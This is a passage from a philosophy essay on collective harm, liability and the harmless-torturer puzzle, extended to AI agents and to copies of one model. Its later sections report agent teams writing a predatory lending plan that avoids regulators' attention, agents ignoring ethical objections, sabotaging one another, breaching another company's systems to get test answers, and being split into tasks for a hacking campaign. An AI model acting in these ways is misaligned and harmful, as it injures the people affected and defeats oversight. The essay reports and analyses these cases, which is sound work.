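Kahn admits that this requires more of people, and she would allow exceptions for those with a strong reason to act. But it seems fairer than asking only the twenty to hold back because their group happens to be the smallest.

Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, thinks that the main duty of people who are collectively responsible for serious harm is to stop contributing to it. She is replying to Elizabeth Cripps, who thinks their main duty is to promote collective action. Cripps argues that people can be collectively responsible without a shared aim or organisation, but only if they could have foreseen that their acts would add up to serious harm and each could have avoided contributing without a sacrifice comparable to that harm.

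Placani imagines ten strangers on a subway train, each holding a strap. They don't know that the straps are connected to a rope that is slowly tightening around an innocent person's neck. Each passenger adds too little weight to notice. Then they see their reflection in the window and realise what is happening. Placani thinks each of them should obviously let go if they can, and that the same would be true of a billion passengers.

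It is hard to disagree about the ten passengers, who would lose almost nothing by letting go. But a passenger who let go and did nothing else would also fail the victim, who needs somebody to shout to the other nine, so the example also supports Cripps. With a billion passengers, organising the others would matter even more, because one person letting go would barely loosen the rope.

### May someone use force against a harmless torturer?

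If the torturers won't hold back, may their victims, or somebody acting for them, stop them by force? Philosophers call an attacker "liable" to defensive harm if the attacker has no right against it in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes several accounts of what makes someone liable. On one, the attacker must be to blame for the threat. On another, it is enough to be morally responsible for it, like a careful driver who knows that driving is risky and then loses control of the car. On a third, it is enough that the attacker will violate the victim's rights unless stopped.

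The torturers know what the machines are for, so they seem responsible enough to be liable to defensive killing, but it is less clear that any one of them threatens enough harm. In *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, McMahan points out that if the only way to stop someone from painfully pinching you is to kill them, you have to put up with the pinch. A single turn of the switch hurts each victim much less than a pinch. If a defender may consider only what a torturer does to each victim separately, killing him would be grossly disproportionate. The case for killing him is much stronger if Parfit is right that the torturer's thousand tiny harms add up to one person's agony, and if defenders may add up harms to different people.

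McMahan also thinks that nobody can be liable to a harm that would do no good. He imagines a thousand killers who come for the same victim one after another. Killing the first gives her only another second or two of terror before the next arrives. Killing him might be useful if she also kills the other 999, but she may kill them only if they are liable too, and the same problem arises for each of them. McMahan calls this reasoning apparently circular, though he suspects most people would allow her to kill all thousand if they were fully to blame.

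The same difficulty arises for the torturers if one turn makes no difference. Shooting one of them would then spare nobody any pain, but a guard who stopped them all at once would save a thousand people from agony. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of many people seems liable to be killed in some cases but not in others, depending partly on what others are doing.

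Another question is whether one torturer may be harmed to stop the others. In an example adapted from Victor Tadros, Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne. Both hit men arrive at once, and Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's hit man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. Many people think he may do this, even though each would be stopping a bullet from a killer the other hired. If so, perhaps the guard could push one torturer into the power cable to shut down all the machines. Allowing this would avoid the problem of effectiveness, but it requires some limit on whose threats a person can be used to stop.

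### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can't easily rerun a government's decision with one official in place of a thousand. They can do something close to this with AI agents, by giving the same job to a team and to a single agent running on the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (April 2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported the results of this comparison on 12 tasks at the AI company Anthropic.

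Ten of the tasks asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients should receive treatment for sepsis. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. An AI judge scored the ethics of the business plans using principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The software's ethics score depended on how many false news stories it recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed.

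With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer lending. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. According to a summary of the study by Shen and colleagues, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and proposed a programme to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and explained how to minimise regulators' attention.

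Single agents refused to write a plan more often than teams did, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score. But refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing where they came from also found the single agents' plans more ethical, scoring them 0.72 on average against 0.38 for the teams' plans.

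Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and identified the division of labour as one of two main causes. A manager agent split the job into parts, and the agents that searched the web or made financial projections paid attention only to their own part. Often no agent kept track of the ethical goal. In the news task, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed rules to filter out suspicious stories, while the teams mostly built systems with no such safeguards.

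The other cause was that objections had no effect. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these agents and then stopped including them in the conversation. In one run of the news task, an agent planned to maximise misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

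This is only partly a case in which a group does badly though none of its members do. The agent that searched the web may have done nothing wrong, but the one that wrote the lending plan wrote a bad one, and others ignored warnings. The study shows that agents that behave well alone may behave badly in a team.

Thompson's approach is to look for the people who arranged the work. A company that sets up a team like this decides whether any agent has the job of checking the whole plan, and whether an objection can stop it. The company might have pleaded ignorance before anyone had studied such teams, but that excuse is weaker now that researchers have published the pattern. The company should know about it, just as an executive should know that hurried crews skip safety checks. Adding a reviewer may not be enough, since the reviewers in the software tasks often ran the existing tests and approved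 the work.

The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents. The gap was much smaller in most tasks with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the scores of single agents and teams by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for teamwork. Dividing work among agents therefore doesn't always make the result less ethical. How a team was organised mattered little across the 90 consultancy teams, though teams did worse on ethics when more of their agents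 had instructions to ignore it.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and few published tests cover groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson found that Anthropic's report on the later Claude Opus 5 included only basic tests of what groups can do. He also describes a newer Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase had slightly different instructions, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage.

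Anderson also discusses an incident that OpenAI described at a security conference that month. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. In its written reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

Responsibility is clearer when a person divides up the work to hide its purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The hackers knew the whole plan and controlled it, even if none of the agents could see it all, so dividing the work doesn't excuse them.

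### When the hands are copies

AI agents may all be copies of the same model, whether they work in one team or in millions of unconnected conversations. This changes the puzzle of the Harmless Torturers. Each torturer's excuse assumes that the other 999 people will do the same thing whatever he does, which is reasonable if they are strangers who make up their own minds. But suppose copies of one AI model control all thousand buttons and receive the same instructions. If one copy presses its button, the others will almost certainly press theirs, and if one refuses, the others will almost certainly refuse. The realistic outcomes are then that nearly all the buttons are pressed or nearly none are. Each copy's choice therefore works more like a policy for the whole group than a single act that makes no difference.

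The shop with a buffer sells about 9,750 chickens a month and cuts its order by 500 only if sales fall below 9,500. One customer who gives up chicken will almost certainly have no effect, and can use that as an excuse to keep buying it. Now suppose 500 customers let copies of the same AI model do their shopping, and each copy buys one chicken a month. If the model stops buying chicken, sales fall to about 9,250 and the shop orders 500 fewer birds, so the same excuse doesn't work for a policy that covers all 500 customers.

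Small risks add up in the same way. Suppose ten million people ask a model the same question, and one in a million of them wants the answer in order to hurt somebody. The chance of helping such a person is tiny in any one conversation, but a policy of answering would help about ten of them. It would also help 9,999,990 other people, so thinking about policies doesn't always lead to more caution. If the risks are independent, the expected harm and the expected benefit are both ten million times as large as in one conversation, so the balance between them is the same, but nobody can dismiss the harm as too unlikely to consider.

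Anthropic makes a similar point in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The constitution says that because copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer, but it can grant others even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer.

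The idea of a policy fits the developer best, because retraining a model changes what all its copies do. The company can also look for patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. It therefore has much of the knowledge and control that individual contributors usually lack. Thompson's problem can return inside the company, where many people may have shaped the model, but the company can't say that its own decision made no difference.

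When a single copy refuses a request, the other copies refuse because they respond to the same considerations in the same way, not because its refusal causes theirs. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of connection gives someone a reason to act. But a copy that expects the others to reason as it does would be making a factual mistake if it assumed they would keep pressing their buttons whatever it decided.

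The comparison with a policy has limits. Copies can have different instructions and information, the same model may give different answers to the same question, and other companies' models may behave differently. If George and his rival for the laboratory job were copies of one model, George couldn't excuse accepting the job by assuming that his rival would take it if he refused. He could still use that excuse if the rival were a different model with fewer scruples.

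Correlation also weakens some safeguards. If one copy makes a mistake, others are likely to make it too, including a copy assigned to check the work. Anderson therefore recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family.

Anthropic's constitution applies the idea of many hands to seizures of power. People who tried to take power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers, officials and other citizens to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic worries that AI systems could make that cooperation unnecessary, so it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands and to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might have. But a thousand copies of one model are much more likely than a thousand soldiers to all obey or all refuse.
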